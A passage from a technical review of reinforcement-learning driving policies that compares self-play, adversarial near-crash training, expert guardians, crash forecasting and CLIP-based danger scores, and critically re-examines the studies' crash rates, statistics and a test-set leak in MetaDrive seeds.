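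This is also one of the few comparisons that report cost. The cost fell by 16% from the first row to the last, while the crash rate fell by 37%. The cost probably includes other events, such as leaving the road, that training on attacks does less to prevent.

Near misses are solvable by definition, since the car avoided a crash. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a training method that combines near misses with crashes. In simulated tests, near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes, so they supply far more examples. The team reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the university's test track, though the announcement gives no crash rates. The team's leader, Henry Liu, describes a "seesaw problem", in which a new weakness appears elsewhere after training fixes one. The cross-tests of SAGE and CAT show a mild form of this.

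### How much of the training should be dangerous

*RiskStage* (2026) tests whether planners, networks that turn camera images into a planned path, benefit from training only on near-crashes. It fine-tunes each of three planners on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% near-crash scenes, using the same number of training steps each time.

The best share of near-crashes in the training data depended on the test. In the open-loop test, where the planner proposes a path but the car doesn't follow it, all three planners had the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes after training on near-crashes alone. In the closed-loop test, where the car follows the planned path and an early mistake can lead to a later one, the planners' overall driving scores were highest with 25% or 50% near-crashes. Those scores don't measure crashes alone, but they suggest that a planner still needs training in ordinary traffic.

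Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, found a similar mismatch between tests. After training on generated near-crashes, the UniAD planner improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop ones, and the benefit differed between planners. A low collision rate for proposed paths is therefore weak evidence that the car will crash less when it drives itself.

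The reinforcement learning methods introduce danger gradually. Mei and colleagues raise the chance of creating a new attack at the start of an episode from zero to 90% by the middle of training. This final rate is far above the best shares in *RiskStage*, but the policies and tests differ too much to say which is better.

### Variety that reached the test

Training on near-crashes fitted to the policy's current weaknesses reduced crashes most clearly, and crashes also fell in ordinary recorded traffic. Training with varied traffic density and connected blocks of road improved driving on new generated roads, but those experiments didn't report crashes separately. Adding more generated maps did not help on recorded roads, and training against one style of attack only partly protected the policy against another.

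A plausible reading is that variety helps when it adds situations that the test also contains. If so, the 300 single-block maps and the extra generated maps both failed because they lacked the situations the car would meet later, and producing more of the same maps could not add them.

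## Recorded traffic at scale: from 100 to 100,000 training scenes

MetaDrive's experiments used at most 1,000 recorded training scenes, and only one car in each scene learned. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100,000 scenes and let every car learn. A policy trained on 10,000 scenes crashed hardly more often in unseen scenes than in its training scenes. Later experiments with similar policies suggest that this result depends heavily on how the other cars in the test are controlled.

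### One policy in every car

The experiments ran in GPUDrive, a simulator that holds about 160,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene lasts nine seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. GPUDrive rebuilds the road and puts every vehicle at its recorded starting point. Each vehicle then has to reach the place where its human driver ended up, but it can take any route at any speed. The human drivers got there within nine seconds, so every goal is assumed to be reachable.

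The policy trains by self-play, with copies of it controlling all the vehicles in a scene, up to 64. Each copy receives the positions, headings and speeds of the vehicles within 50 metres, along with up to 200 points that mark the road. It has no memory and isn't given the other vehicles' destinations. The input is a list of objects, though *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images. PPO trains one small network, with about 50,000 weights, on the experience of all the copies. At first they drive at random and crash constantly, but the traffic around each vehicle improves as the network does.

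A vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. As in the PGDrive safety experiment, it can carry on after a crash. A vehicle that hits one other car on the way to its goal still earns 0.25, while one that never moves earns nothing. Also as in PGDrive, waiting a second for a gap reduces the reward still to come by only about a tenth, so waiting is better than risking a collision as long as there is time left. If waiting would mean missing the nine-second deadline, the vehicle can expect more reward from driving on and risking a collision.

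### Ten thousand scenes and almost no gap

Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. The paper plots the results for the smaller sets without giving numbers. For the policy trained on 10,000 scenes, it reports these average shares of vehicles per scene:

| Outcome | Training scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
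| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Ran out of time | 0.13% | 0.14% |

The gap in collision rates is 0.06 percentage points. The variation between scenes suggests a sampling error of about 0.04 points, so the gap could easily be chance. This estimate ignores differences between training runs. The paper reports no significant gap with 10,000 or more training scenes.

These rates make performance look somewhat better than it is, because many vehicles start right beside their goals and only have to stay put. Among vehicles with more than two metres to drive, 99.40% reached the goal, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

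A collision rate of 0.5% in nine-second drives is one crash per 1,800 seconds of driving, which matches the paper's own estimate of about one every 30 minutes. At 40 km/h, that is one crash every 20 kilometres. The paper cites one police-reported crash about every 800,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The policy therefore crashes over a thousand times as often per kilometre as the San Francisco drivers, although the comparison is rough because the simulator counts even the lightest touch.

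### The scenes that remained unsolved

In about 9% of the test scenes, at least one vehicle crashed, left the road or failed to arrive. (The paper reports 896 of 10,000 scenes in one place and 862 in another.) The failure rate per vehicle can still be below 1%, because a scene contains many vehicles and usually only one failed.

The worst scenes had features that are rare in the recordings or that require drivers to coordinate. Vehicles left the road in roundabouts, tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks, and long vehicles had the most trouble. Collisions were concentrated in junctions, on fast highways and in crowds, where one car has to let another go first. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Some vehicles with distant goals tried to squeeze past others to arrive in time, which the reward would encourage.

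Ten thousand recorded scenes almost certainly include roundabouts, so the problem looks more like too little practice with this hazard than its absence from the training set.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policy on manoeuvres it had rarely practised by moving the goals behind the cars. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data make a U-turn or reverse, and most of those that reverse are leaving a parking space. The researchers picked 13 test scenes, with 27 vehicles in total, that the policy had solved perfectly. Only 53.5% of the vehicles reached the new goals. The collision rate rose from zero to 10.0%, and the off-road rate from zero to 6.7%.

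The rise in collisions is more worrying than the fall in arrivals. The roads and starting positions were the same as before, and a policy that failed to turn the car round could have stopped it, but about one in ten cars hit something. We would expect this from Ghosh and colleagues' argument about caution, since training had never rewarded the policy for recognising situations it couldn't handle.

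The researchers then trained the policy further on the 13 altered scenes, and within 15 minutes every vehicle reached its goal. The test used the same 13 scenes as the extra training, so it doesn't show whether the policy learned to make U-turns in general or only 27 particular manoeuvres. The paper doesn't report a test on other scenes with goals behind the cars, or whether the policy still drove as well as before in ordinary scenes.

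### Why this is not a repeat of the PGDrive experiment

This experiment differs too much from the PGDrive one, which stopped at 1,000 generated roads, for their results to be placed on the same curve or used together to conclude that the gap in safety closes at around 10,000 scenes.

In PGDrive, one car learned among vehicles that followed a fixed formula, and the same seed always produced the same traffic. In GPUDrive, every vehicle learns, so the traffic in a given scene changes during training. A car can't memorise that a junction is clear after four seconds, because another car may cross it at that moment once the policy has been updated. The policy also practises each scene from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, so 10,000 recorded scenes provide far more than 10,000 situations to learn from.

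Copies of the policy also drive the other cars in the test. Suppose that two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. They won't crash if both drivers have learned that the car on the left waits, or if both have learned the opposite rule. But if they have learned different rules, both may wait or both may go. Testing a policy among its own copies therefore shows how it handles new roads, but not how it handles drivers with different habits.

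The crash penalty is part of the reward, and there is no separate cost limit. The experiment therefore can't show whether a policy that satisfies a limit in training would still satisfy it on new roads, which was the central question in the PGDrive safety experiment. The collision rates also aren't comparable with MetaDrive's costs, because GPUDrive measures the share of vehicles that hit anything in nine seconds of ordinary traffic, while MetaDrive counts the crashes in a whole drive.

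### When someone else drives the other cars

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play on Waymo scenes, then tested the same policy in different traffic on 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes. They used PufferDrive, a newer simulator that runs hundreds of thousands of steps per second on one consumer graphics card.

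When copies of the policy drove all the vehicles, 1.0% collided. When the policy drove one car and the others replayed their recorded paths, that car collided in 2.7% of scenes.

Most of these crashes were collisions the paper calls "at fault", meaning the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. They made up 2.1 of the 2.7 percentage points, though a few may have been unavoidable because a replayed car cut in sharply. Only a minority of the crashes happened because replayed vehicles can't brake and sometimes hit the policy's car from behind. The self-play policy drove fast and went through narrow gaps, which works when the other cars are copies of itself that make room.

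The researchers also trained policies with one learner among replayed vehicles. These policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3% in replayed traffic, but 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove every vehicle. Each kind of policy did best in the traffic it had trained in, much as policies trained on one style of attack did best against that style.

Their main remedy was to train a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then penalise the self-play policy for departing too far from what this network would do. Collisions with replayed traffic fell from 2.7% to 2.0%, and at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. The policy left more room and gave way more often, but it also went off the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

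The same paper supplies the numbers on training-set size that the 2025 paper only plotted. On ordinary unseen scenes, the self-play policy's collision rate in replayed traffic fell from 25.2% with ten training scenes to about 2% with 50,000. The next table gives collision rates for 200 test scenes chosen because many vehicles' paths cross:

| Training scenes | Self-play, rule-based traffic | Self-play, replayed traffic | Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving, replayed traffic |
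|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 50.1% | 37.6% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 34.3% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 12.2% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 8.7% | 6.0% |

Most of the improvement comes by 1,000 scenes. Training on fifty times as many reduces the self-play policy's collisions with replayed traffic by less than a further third. This is roughly what we would expect if the remaining hazards were rare combinations. But the added scenes also contain no new kinds of driver, which could explain the small reduction too, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the table.

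Longer training doesn't seem to prevent collisions with unfamiliar drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies in PufferDrive for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. With a simple reward for arriving without a crash, the at-fault collision rate was close to zero throughout when copies of the policy drove the other cars. Against traffic that followed the intelligent driver model, the rate was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even wider gap.

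Rule-based vehicles brake for a car in front of them, so the extra crashes can't all come from traffic that ignores the policy's car. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies overfit to their training opponents.

### Gigaflow: eight maps and 1.6 billion kilometres

Gigaflow, a much larger self-play project described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), used only eight base maps. Each had 4 to 40 kilometres of lanes, for a total of 136 kilometres. The simulator stretched, sheared and mirrored these maps at random. It placed up to 150 road users at random points and gave each a goal on the map, often with waypoints.

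It also varied how road users behaved. One network controlled cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and each road user had its own weights for reward terms such as the penalties for collisions and for running red lights. The network received these weights as an input, so the same policy could drive cautiously or recklessly depending on them. It did not receive the weights of other road users, so it had to cope with both cautious and reckless neighbours without knowing in advance which they were.

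In a replication attempt, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) drew each vehicle's collision penalty at random. Vehicles with a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. The other cars thus got regular practice driving near vehicles that were penalised little for crashing.

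Gigaflow's policy trained for a trillion steps, equal to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator for Waymo's recordings) benchmarks. The policy beat the best earlier results on all three, including those of systems designed for a single benchmark.

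CARLA is the weakest of these as a test of new roads, because Gigaflow's training maps were themselves variants of CARLA maps. nuPlan and Waymax use roads from real cities that the policy had never trained on. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes (1.3%) and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes (0.4%). Gigaflow's developers examined every collision. They attributed all 15 in nuPlan to other road users or to faulty data, such as vehicles that appeared inside the policy's car. They judged only five of those in Waymax to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These judgements are the developers' own, though they published videos of the incidents.

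In both benchmarks, versions of the intelligent driver model controlled the other vehicles. Gigaflow thus passed the kind of test on which Distelzweig and colleagues' policies did badly. These researchers attribute Gigaflow's success to its varied reward weights combined with an extreme amount of training.

Even so, Gigaflow's most striking figure comes from traffic made up of its own copies, where the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For this test, the researchers set every driver to a cautious style, reduced the random disturbances and let the policy act more often.

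Each Waymax scene is shorter than 100 metres, so all 44,097 total less than 4,410 kilometres. Five avoidable crashes in that distance is at best one every 880 kilometres. Benchmark scenes may well be harder per kilometre than a long drive, because they often begin in the middle of an interaction. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the lower one comes from the test with unfamiliar drivers.

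### Maps or interactions

Gigaflow seems to suggest that a policy needs few maps if its encounters with other road users are varied enough. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play paper, likewise attributes Gigaflow's diversity mainly to the varied inputs that set each driver's behaviour.

Gigaflow used only eight base maps, but it drew new traffic, starts and destinations each time, so its supply of scenes was practically unlimited. The maps also contain many junctions, and random stretching changes their shapes. A nine-second Waymo scene has only a short piece of road, with fixed starting points and goals. Ten of those scenes were far too few for Cornelisse and colleagues' policies, even though every vehicle was learning, so self-play evidently doesn't make up for a severe shortage of roads.

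Training on more road doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Sisask and colleagues trained on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes, more than three times as much as Gigaflow had. The better of their policies collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow in the same table. In CARLA, it sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns, and the researchers suspect these turns were unlike anything in Tartu. They also blame the policy's heavy reliance on other vehicles cooperating. When it pulled out to pass a car and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles would brake and then neither would give way.

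This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. The Tartu network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, the rewards differed, and the better policy had 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500.

On balance, the evidence fits the view that a policy needs to train on enough different roads to meet the common layouts, and that beyond that point the variety of drivers probably matters more. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to test this properly, which would vary the number of maps and the range of driving styles independently, keep the network and the length of training the same, and test every policy in traffic that none of them had trained with.

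### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

Gigaflow's developers chose which reward weights to vary. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead use the training process to find difficult interactions. In each PufferDrive episode, half of the vehicles are "neutral" and receive the ordinary driving reward. The other half, the probing vehicles, receive an extra reward for making their neighbours uncertain.

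To estimate a vehicle's uncertainty, the method runs the policy network five times on the same observation, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the five versions disagree about what to do, or about how much reward to expect, the uncertainty U is high. The extra reward for a probing vehicle is

average over its 3 nearest neighbours of [U now − U one step earlier]

If one neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.2 to 0.5, another's stays at 0.1 and the third's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the probing vehicle earns the average change, (0.3 + 0 − 0.1) / 3, or about 0.07. Rewarding the change stops it from earning reward just by staying near a vehicle whose uncertainty is already high. As the neutral vehicles learn to handle one kind of difficult situation, the probing vehicles have to find another. In the test, the policy drives only neutral vehicles.

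Marvi and colleagues trained on Waymo scenes and tested on unseen Waymo scenes, on nuPlan and on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded driving. These are the results for standard self-play and for their method:

| Test | Reached goal, standard | Reached goal, with probing | Collided, standard | Collided, with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, policy drives every car | 99.64% | 99.72% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
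| nuPlan, replayed traffic | 98.27% | 99.24% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2, replayed traffic | 89.33% | 93.05% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The paper presents this as better transfer, and the policies do reach their goals more often. The paper's headline score rose from 97.97% to 99.12% on nuPlan and from 78.03% to 82.39% on Argoverse 2. But collision rates on these two datasets hardly changed, and the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. On Waymo, the method had more collisions than standard self-play.

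The headline score is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision. If 9.53% of the nuPlan drives included a collision, the score can't be higher than 90.47%, but the paper reports 99.12%. The Waymo results have the same discrepancy, and the paper doesn't explain it. The separate arrival and collision rates are probably more reliable.

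Standard self-play reached its goal in nearly all the Waymo drives, so its lower collision rate can't come from not driving. This matters because, as Marvi and colleagues object, an overly cautious car can also have a low collision rate, as behaviour cloning did in MetaDrive.

For comparison, they trained a small imitation of Gigaflow's approach that varied three reward weights between drivers. It did worse than standard self-play on all three datasets, with a collision rate of 4.60% on Waymo. Varied driving styles thus don't automatically produce a better driver. However, the imitation trained for 1.5 billion steps and Gigaflow for a trillion, and a policy that has to learn many styles may need much more training before it drives well in any of them.

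The uncertainty estimate may be more useful for safety than the probing. In unseen Waymo scenes, about 1% of the least uncertain tenth of vehicles crashed, left the road or failed to arrive, compared with 15% of the most uncertain tenth. This is more encouraging than most results for ensembles. However, the policy drove among copies of itself, and the paper doesn't report whether the estimate also predicts failures in replayed traffic, where crashes were much more common.

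### Why collisions reached 9.5% on nuPlan

Collisions were four to five times as common on nuPlan as on Waymo, both with and without probing, so the probing vehicles didn't cause the difference. Marvi and colleagues attribute it to log replay.

Suppose a recorded driver went through a junction at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The policy replaces that driver and slows to 5 metres per second as a precaution. A real driver would brake, but the replayed car keeps going at 10 metres per second and hits the policy's car three seconds later. Driving faster than the recorded driver can be just as dangerous, because a replayed car that is about to merge won't brake to avoid a collision.

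The explanation is plausible, but the test changed the traffic and the dataset at the same time. When Cornelisse and colleagues changed only the traffic in a 2026 experiment, collisions rose from 1.0% to 2.7%, a large increase but smaller than the fourfold to fivefold increase in this test. The rest of the increase may come from nuPlan's different roads and recordings.

Another result suggests that making traffic react to the car wouldn't fully solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a self-play policy on nuPlan's own maps and tested it in nuPlan's simulator, where the other vehicles brake for the car. It scored 91.46 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which corresponds to a crash in roughly one scene in twelve. Despite the familiar maps and reactive traffic, that is about as often as Marvi and colleagues' policies crashed among replayed cars, although the change of simulator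 may have caused some of the crashes.

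## Guardians, risk prediction and vision-language models: changing the training instead of the scenes

Self-play and altered recordings change the traffic that a policy meets in training. Other methods keep the same scenes and give the policy more information about danger. One uses an expert driver that takes over, another uses a forecast of the next crash, and a third uses a ready-made network that compares camera images with descriptions of accidents. Researchers tested all three in MetaDrive on scenes meant to be new to the policy, but one study's test scenes were in fact training scenes.

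### An expert that can take the wheel

Learner drivers can practise on real roads because an instructor beside them can brake. Peng, Li and colleagues copied this arrangement in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their method, EGPO, pairs the learning policy with a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose it in the same situation. If the likelihood is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the learner's action. Otherwise the expert acts, and EGPO records an intervention.

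Suppose the threshold η is 0.05 and the car is approaching a parked van. If the expert assigns a likelihood of 0.3 to easing off and 0.01 to accelerating, the learner may ease off but can't accelerate. A higher threshold makes training safer but leaves the learner less room to explore, and results got worse above 0.05. At a threshold of zero, the expert never steps in and the method becomes ordinary SAC.

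Interventions enter the learning objective as a cost. The method solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R − λ(I − k)]

where I is the number of interventions in an episode and k is the highest acceptable average. This is the Lagrangian method with interventions in place of crashes, and λ follows the damped update of Stooke and colleagues.

The expert's actions also serve as demonstrations. In situations where the expert took over, training adds a term to the error that the Q network has to reduce:

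β × (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the expert's actions)

Here β sets the strength of the term. Reducing the term lowers the estimated value of the action the learner proposed and raises that of the action the expert took.

The limit on interventions was essential. Without it, the learner steered straight for the edge of the road, because the expert then took over and earned the reward. When tested without the expert, the learner left the road every time, with a success rate of 0% and a cost of 1.00.

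Counting interventions could also stop λ from falling to zero once a policy no longer crashes on its training roads, because the guardian still records an intervention whenever the expert would have been very unlikely to choose the policy's action. Training should then continue to penalise careless driving even when it doesn't cause a crash, though the experiments did not test this separately.

### Fewer crashes than the teacher

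Peng and colleagues trained on 100 scenes and tested on 50 others, with the guardian switched off. Each collision added 1 to the cost. These are the main test results, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Test cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 8.68 | 68% |
| PPO, reward shaping | 3.93 | 41% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.21 | 65% |
| CPO | 1.71 | 21% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.03 | 43% |
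| Conservative Q-learning | 0.24 | 72% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.13 | 57% |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 85% |
| The expert | 1.26 | 86% |

EGPO's cost was 75% lower than SAC's with the Lagrangian method, and it reached its destination more often, so it wasn't safer merely because it drove less. Its cost was also lower than that of the expert that taught it. One possible reason is that the expert picks its actions partly at random and sometimes picks a bad one. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since results varied between runs (±0.35 for EGPO and ±0.57 for the expert).

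The comparison with SAC favours EGPO. Both methods trained for about 200,000 steps of driving, but EGPO also had help from an expert that had trained for much longer, with a doubled crash cost and extra penalties for dangerous actions. A fairer comparison is with conservative Q-learning and behaviour cloning, which learned from 250,000 steps of the same expert's driving. Both had a lower test cost than EGPO, even per completed drive (0.33 and 0.23, against 0.66). However, EGPO completes more drives than either, and it drives much faster than behaviour cloning, at 27.5 km/h compared with 15.

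Much of the improvement in safety therefore seems to come from having a good expert to learn from, whether or not it intervenes. In MetaDrive's own baselines, conservative Q-learning learned from recordings of human driving instead and did far worse. The guardian's quality also matters. When Peng and colleagues used experts with success rates of only 60% and 30%, the car crashed more in training and the finished policy earned less reward. Replacing the switch with a rule that intervened whenever the car came too close to a vehicle or the road's edge raised the test cost to 0.91 and cut success to 57%.

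They also tried a human guardian, and the policy reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, while SAC with the Lagrangian method needed 185,000 for a similar result. That experiment used a single training map, so it is evidence of faster learning but not of safer driving on new roads.

### Predicting the time to the next crash

Mani and colleagues call their crash forecasts safety representations. After each drive, the method labels every step with the number of steps until the next unsafe event. If the car crashed at step 80, step 70 gets the label 10. A step with no unsafe event within a fixed horizon gets the horizon's length as its label. A network then learns to predict these labels from the car's observations.

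The driving version uses a horizon of 60 steps, divided into 30 bins of two steps each. The network outputs a probability for each bin and is trained to give the correct bin a high probability. The policy receives all 30 probabilities alongside its usual observations, so it can distinguish a likely crash in one second from a possible crash in five.

These labels improve on the blocker from the lava experiments, which learned only from the last move before a catastrophe. They mark the whole approach to a crash, including the part where braking would still help. The policy also learns for itself how to respond to the forecast, which doesn't forbid any action. But the forecasting network trains on the same scenes as the policy, so neither has trained on the hazards missing from those scenes.

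Mani and colleagues mainly studied crashes during learning. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested the idea on recorded scenes the policies had not seen. It used 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes from Waymo, and the same numbers from nuPlan's Boston recordings. The other vehicles reacted to the policy's car. A collision or a departure from the road had a cost of 2.

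They trained five constrained methods with and without the forecast. Besides CPO and PPO with the Lagrangian method, these were TRPO-PID, which uses the damped Lagrangian update, and two others called OnCRPO and P3O. Each arrow leads from the result without the forecast to the result with it:

| Method | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
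| PPO, Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The forecast lowered the average cost of the five methods by 27% on Waymo but raised it by 15% on nuPlan, because the costs of TRPO-PID and OnCRPO more than doubled there. Only P3O improved both cost and success on both datasets. CPO became more cautious, with a lower cost but also a lower success rate, especially on Waymo.

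### What the effect sizes measure

Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the policies scene by scene with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reported large effect sizes for several improvements. With PPO and the Lagrangian method on Waymo, the effect size was 0.85 for success and 0.78 for cost. By the convention they used, anything from 0.5 upwards counts as large. Their formula is

r = |z| / √n

where z is the test statistic and n is the sample size.

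An r of 0.85 for success isn't possible if n is the full 1,000 scenes. Success rose from 81% to 90%, a net gain of 90 scenes. z is largest if exactly 90 scenes changed and all improved, which gives z = √90 ≈ 9.5 and r = 0.30. The published value is possible only if n excludes scenes where the two policies had the same result. It would then mean that nearly all the changes went in the same direction, but it wouldn't measure how much success rose. The nine-point rise is easier to interpret.

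The tests also treat the 1,000 scenes as the sample. They can show that one set of trained policies did better than another on such scenes, but they don't show that the difference would appear again if the policies were retrained. A test of that would have to treat the four training runs per method as the sample.

### Training on one dataset and testing on the other

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested each policy on the dataset it had not trained on:

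| Method | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | Success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.12 → 2.63 | 76% → 72% | 2.13 → 0.86 | 79% → 83% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 3.49 → 1.45 | 75% → 60% | 2.85 → 1.61 | 65% → 49% |
| TRPO-PID | 2.95 → 5.43 | 42% → 69% | 9.70 → 3.25 | 56% → 65% |
| OnCRPO | 7.61 → 3.81 | 90% → 71% | 2.50 → 4.56 | 75% → 77% |
| P3O | 2.22 → 2.68 | 74% → 92% | 3.23 → 1.79 | 75% → 56% |

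In the Waymo tests, policies without the forecast had an average cost of 1.95 if they had trained on Waymo and 3.68 if they had trained on nuPlan. With the forecast, the averages fell to 1.43 and 3.20, but the gap between them stayed at about 1.75.

The forecast seems to do better in the nuPlan tests, where it lowered the average cost of policies trained on Waymo from 4.08 to 2.41. But TRPO-PID alone accounts for more than three quarters of that reduction, and OnCRPO got worse.

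PPO with the Lagrangian method is the only one of the five whose cost fell in all four settings, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend this combination where safety matters most. But its success rate fell in three of the four. When it moved from nuPlan to Waymo, its cost dropped by 58%, but the average share of the route it completed also dropped, from 73% to 37%. Relative to the distance covered, the cost fell by only about 18%, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from driving less.

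The researchers also conclude that Waymo prepares a policy better for nuPlan than the reverse because its scenes are more varied, with more vehicles (85 on average, against 52), longer routes and more junctions. The success rates of policies without the forecast fit this view. On Waymo, policies trained on nuPlan succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than those trained on Waymo. On nuPlan, the equivalent gap was about 5 points. The increase in cost was nearly the same in both directions.

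The forecast helped more clearly when the researchers added random noise to the simulated lidar. Even at fairly low noise levels, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, while CPO with the forecast stayed below 3. This protection is useful when a sensor is poor, but driving on an unfamiliar road is a different problem.

### Comparing the view with a description of a crash

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text together. CLIP, a widely used one, can score how well a sentence fits a picture. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a frozen CLIP, with no further training, to compare each camera image with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" (in MetaDrive, "car" replaces "racecar"). The average match gives a danger score c between 0 and 1.

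They wanted the penalty weight λ to rise before crashes accumulate, so they added the score to the Lagrangian update:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.035 × (average cost − 25) + 0.01 × (average c − 0.5))

The method also adds a small reward when the image matches a description of safe driving. A confidence weight reduces CLIP's influence on images where its scores are inconclusive. The danger score isn't an input to the policy, so the policy can learn from it in training but can't use it to detect danger on the road.

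As written, the new term is too small to have much effect. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, the average score was between 0.602 and 0.604 in every run, even though some of the resulting policies were far more dangerous than others. The term therefore adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to λ at each update, which is equivalent to lowering the cost limit from 25 to 24.97.

Results from the racing simulator where Tetteh and Fleming did most of their tests support the same conclusion. Without the confidence weight, removing the new term raised the average cost on the track with the most obstacles only from 40.2 to 40.7. They acknowledge that the term is the weakest of their contributions on that track.

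The bonus for safe-looking images also complicates Tetteh and Fleming's claim that the racing policy stays within the cost limit while earning substantial reward. With a weight of 0.1, a typical match of about 0.64 and 1,000 steps, the bonus adds about 64 points regardless of how the car drives. The versions without the confidence weight earned 64 points. On new tracks, the full method's average reward was 0.07, and Tetteh and Fleming describe a rival policy with 0.10 as making almost no progress.

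### One good result in three

In MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming compared their full method with plain PPO and the Lagrangian method at three levels of difficulty. They call a drive a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit. Each trained policy drove 20 test scenes:

| Difficulty | Catastrophes, plain | Catastrophes, with CLIP | Average cost, plain | Average cost, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
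| Easy | 30% | 35% | 175 | 173 |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 212 | 131 |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 157 | 166 |

Their explanation is that merging traffic at the medium level is visible for several steps before a collision. At the easy level the camera seldom shows a collision coming, and at the hard level other vehicles appear from behind obstructions too late. This is plausible, but it would matter more if the danger score had a larger effect on λ.

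The medium result is also less certain than its reported confidence interval suggests. Tetteh and Fleming give a 95% interval of 5 to 26 percentage points for the reduction in catastrophe rate, but this treats the 100 drives with each method as independent when they come from only five trained policies. The plain policies had catastrophe rates of 15%, 25%, 45%, 60% and 60%, and the CLIP policies had rates of 15%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 40%. If each policy counts as one observation, the interval runs from a reduction of about 40 points to an increase of about 10. With one of the five random seeds, adding CLIP raised the rate from 15% to 35%.

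At the hard level, λ ended between 0.10 and 0.93, depending on how many crashes happened early in training. Starting λ at 0.5 instead of near zero lowered the catastrophe rate from 31% to 25%, but one policy's rate rose from 0% to 30%.

### Test scenes that were training scenes

The first MetaDrive tests had given a different result. About 40% of drives ended in catastrophe with either method, which suggested that CLIP made no difference in traffic. Tetteh and Fleming then found a fault in how they had chosen the test scenes. By their account, MetaDrive turns a seed into a scene with the rule

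scene = seed mod number of scenes

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The number of scenes was at its default of 100, so the training set was scenes 0 to 99. For the test they chose seeds 10000 to 10019, which look safely separate. But 10000 mod 100 is 0, 10001 mod 100 is 1, and so on up to 10019 mod 100, which is 19. The car was taking its test on training scenes 0 to 19, and no error message appeared.

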